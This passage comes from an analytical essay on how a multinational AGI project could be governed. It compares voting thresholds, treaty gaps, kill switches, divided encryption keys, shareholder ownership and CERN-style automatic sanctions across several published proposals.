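If every share votes and nobody outside the founding group supports a proposal, the founders can pass it only by voting together. Their combined stake exceeds the required threshold by a third of a percentage point. The eight smaller founders hold almost 1.9% each on average, so any one of them with an average stake could block the proposal.

If companies buy the whole 23%, those shares carry no votes, so the United States holds 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which gives it a two-thirds majority on its own. It has that majority whenever at least 22 points of equity do not vote. It may also have it on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%, unless the project counts unsold shares in the total. The United States would then lose that majority only when other countries had bought more than one point.

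It is also unclear whether the 10% carries votes. The plan includes it in the distribution of votes but reserves influence over decisions for members, and many countries in good standing would not be members. If it doesn't, companies need to buy only 12 points before the United States has two-thirds of the votes.

In all these cases the founders' count restrains the United States, because it would still need five of its eight partners. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the count and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amending the treaty. With 52 of 77 votes, the United States could therefore make any of these decisions without a partner's consent. MacAskill warns that the details are almost certainly wrong in places, and the omission may be an oversight.

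### What the draft treaty does when a vote fails

The draft has no clause on failed votes, disputes between members or withdrawal. Ordinary decisions don't need a clause on failed votes, because one country holds 52% of the vote and a tie is impossible. If a major decision doesn't get a two-thirds majority, the existing arrangement presumably continues, which is cautious on some subjects but reckless on others.

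| Major decision | Likely result if the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | The model stays inside the project |
| Setting limits on what values the model is trained to follow | The project has no agreed limits |
| Adopting a policy that links further development to safety measures | Development waits or goes ahead without a policy; the draft does not settle which |
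| Enforcing the treaty against a member | The member escapes any penalty |

Enforcement is the worst of these. It requires a two-thirds vote, and the draft does not stop an accused member from voting on its own case. If every share votes, the other members can gather at most 48% against the United States, so they could not enforce the treaty against the member they most need to restrain.

Training a larger model is not on the list of major decisions, so an American majority could apparently approve it. The draft also does not define "deploy". If the word covers only release to customers outside the project, the United States could decide alone to let a new model do the project's own research. The members might dispute whether such use was a major decision, and the draft gives no one the authority to settle that.

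Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, closes part of this gap for a project run by the United States alone. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what a model may do. The project would have to show at fixed checkpoints that it was safe to continue, and would otherwise stop. States sharing a project could use the same default, though they would first have to agree on who appointed the experts.

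The draft does assign one question to an expert committee, namely when the project has reached AGI. The treaty is temporary, and its members must replace it within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The 2045 limit reduces the damage if the committee cannot agree, as the 2030 limit would have done for Microsoft's research rights. But the draft does not cover what happens if the members miss the deadline. Intelsat's members missed theirs by about three years, and the temporary terms that favoured the United States stayed in force in the meantime.

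There would also be no rule for a founder that wanted to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a state may not withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The founders could argue for years about whether either exception applied. They would also have to settle whether a departing member could resume training its own large models and whether it would get its investment back.

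Without a deadlock procedure, states would probably settle disagreements by bargaining with whatever they control outside the project. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join, such as withholding the machines that make advanced chips or supplying them to China. Nothing in the draft would prevent the Netherlands or Japan from repeating such a threat after losing a vote. Such threats would limit American power, but the countries best able to make them would be those with the strongest chip industries, whatever their share of the votes.

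### Kill switches and divided keys

Forethought's plan adds two safeguards to voting. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches that shut the computers down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. Both safeguards are meant to protect the other members if the United States seized the data centres once they had produced AGI.

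Cryptographers have a standard way to divide a key so that any agreed number of holders can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7 and two holders must cooperate. A computer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each holder one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can redraw the line and read off 7 where *x* is zero. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any value where *x* is zero. Real systems use far larger numbers, and the computer can require six holders by using a curve that takes six points to determine.

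Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four could keep the weights locked by withholding their parts of the key. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold only 7.5% of the equity but could still block a release that the United States had the votes to approve. The key would in practice restore the founders' count that the draft treaty omits, but the draft also omits the divided key and the kill switches.

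Both devices can enforce a veto, but neither can force anyone to act. Suppose the members vote to unlock a model so that engineers can repair a serious fault, but only five founders supply their parts of the key. The model stays locked, so the engineers cannot repair it. A stronger lock would not help, because the repair depends on someone who refuses to cooperate. The devices therefore suit decisions where blocking action is safer, such as a first release, but are dangerous where the project has to respond quickly.

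The two devices also distribute power differently from the votes. The divided key treats the founders as equals, so six of them could unlock the weights without the United States and run the model on the half of the computers outside its territory, even if the United States had voted to keep it locked. The United States might insist that its part of the key be required, but it would then have a veto over every use of the weights in addition to its majority of the votes.

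It is unclear from the plan whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, a country with 2% of the votes could halt the whole project whenever it was outvoted, and might demand a larger share of the profits for leaving the computers on. TransPerfect's founders used smaller vetoes in much the same way. Requiring several founders to act together would weaken the threat, but it would also weaken the protection in an emergency. One compromise would let any founder stop the computers for a day or two and require three founders to extend the stop.

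A government that occupied a data centre could defeat even a well-designed shutdown switch by cutting the building's outside connections before anyone sent the order. The founders could instead design the chips to stop working unless they regularly received permission from abroad, so that isolating the building would disable them. These safeguards could make a seizure slower and less rewarding, but the weights would still be exposed while the model was running, and the staff would still know how to train another model. Under the plan, the staff would work for a contractor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which are all based in the United States or owned by an American company.

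### Shareholders instead of member states

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments, which avoids joint control by states. Company law would govern the owners, and the government of the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the work. Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of this model.

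Many owners with small stakes are less likely to deadlock than two equal partners. Bostrom suggests that perhaps no single country would hold more than about 20% of the shares. If votes were proportional to shares, no two countries would have a majority between them, and no country could block an ordinary resolution alone. An unhappy government could sell its shares on the stock market, so the company would not need a shotgun clause or an appraiser. But the money from a sale would not reassure a government that feared what the company was about to build.

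Bostrom also allows for classes of shares with different voting power. In his illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand, and the company might allocate class C to its most important backers. If it issued a billion class A shares and a million class C shares, the class C holders would have half of the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. A vote that pitted all of them against everyone else would be tied, so the founders could reintroduce the 50:50 problem through the share structure.

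He gives three reasons for the model. Existing property law may prove more reliable than rules invented for AGI. If powerful people and foreign rivals own shares, they have a reason to protect the company instead of seizing it or racing against it. Governments could also adopt the model soon, because it needs no new international organisation. He considers it fairer than nationalisation as well, since Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. He estimates that dividing AGI equally among Americans alone would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 1 means one person owns everything. The figure for share ownership today is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

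In this model, the host government can forbid a release or halt the training of more advanced models until the company meets its safety standards, and the shareholders cannot vote to overrule it. That makes an urgent pause much easier than under a treaty with nine founders, but a foreign shareholder has no comparable way to stop the host. It could sue, use diplomacy, regulate the company's products at home or, as a last resort, seize a data centre on its own territory. Bostrom mentions a version of the kill switch that several holders would have to activate together.

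The host would reassure foreign owners by promising not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force them to sell. The Dutch government's order against Nexperia shows how quickly a state with strong property rights can intervene when it believes national security is at stake. Bostrom expects wealthy and influential shareholders to resist such an intervention. His model depends on whether their resistance would outweigh the advantage a government expected from controlling AGI itself.

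### Automatic sanctions in place of a vote

Other proposals use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) cites its "shared infrastructure with veto rights" as a precedent for a consortium of AI companies and states. CERN's decisions are harder to block than that phrase suggests. Each member state has one vote on its council, and a simple majority settles most questions, although the members usually look for a consensus first.

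Young does not carry the veto over into the consortium. Core members would have to meet thresholds such as at least 20% of the computing capacity of the leading laboratories and 80% of the best performance on standard tests. They would have full voting rights, but Young leaves the weight of each vote and the required majorities to later research. The proposal relies instead on a default rule. Members would register their plans before each large training run, and would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours of a verified violation of their commitments. Young's reason is that political arguments over penalties have weakened earlier international agreements.

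According to the paper's formula, the chance that a member cheats is at most 1/(1 + *fst*), where *f* is the frequency of audits, *s* the severity of the sanctions and *t* the time until the next agreed milestone. If *fst* is 9, the chance is at most 10%. But Young explains the formula only by intuition, without deriving it or testing it against data, so it shows whether each factor is supposed to raise or lower the chance of cheating, but not how often real members would cheat.

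An automatic sanction prevents the accused member's friends from blocking a penalty, as the snapback did with Iran, but members can still dispute whether there was a violation. Computers can record how much processing power a training run used and check it against a registered plan. They cannot settle whether a model is safe enough to release, and members may disagree about that without anyone breaking a promise. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheating member 80% of the time. The consortium would still need someone to judge the evidence in disputed cases.

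Expulsion also becomes a weaker penalty as the project succeeds. Core members would receive the shared weights in real time, which is their main reason to join. An expelled member would lose access to the next model, but it could keep a copy of the latest one and continue training it alone.
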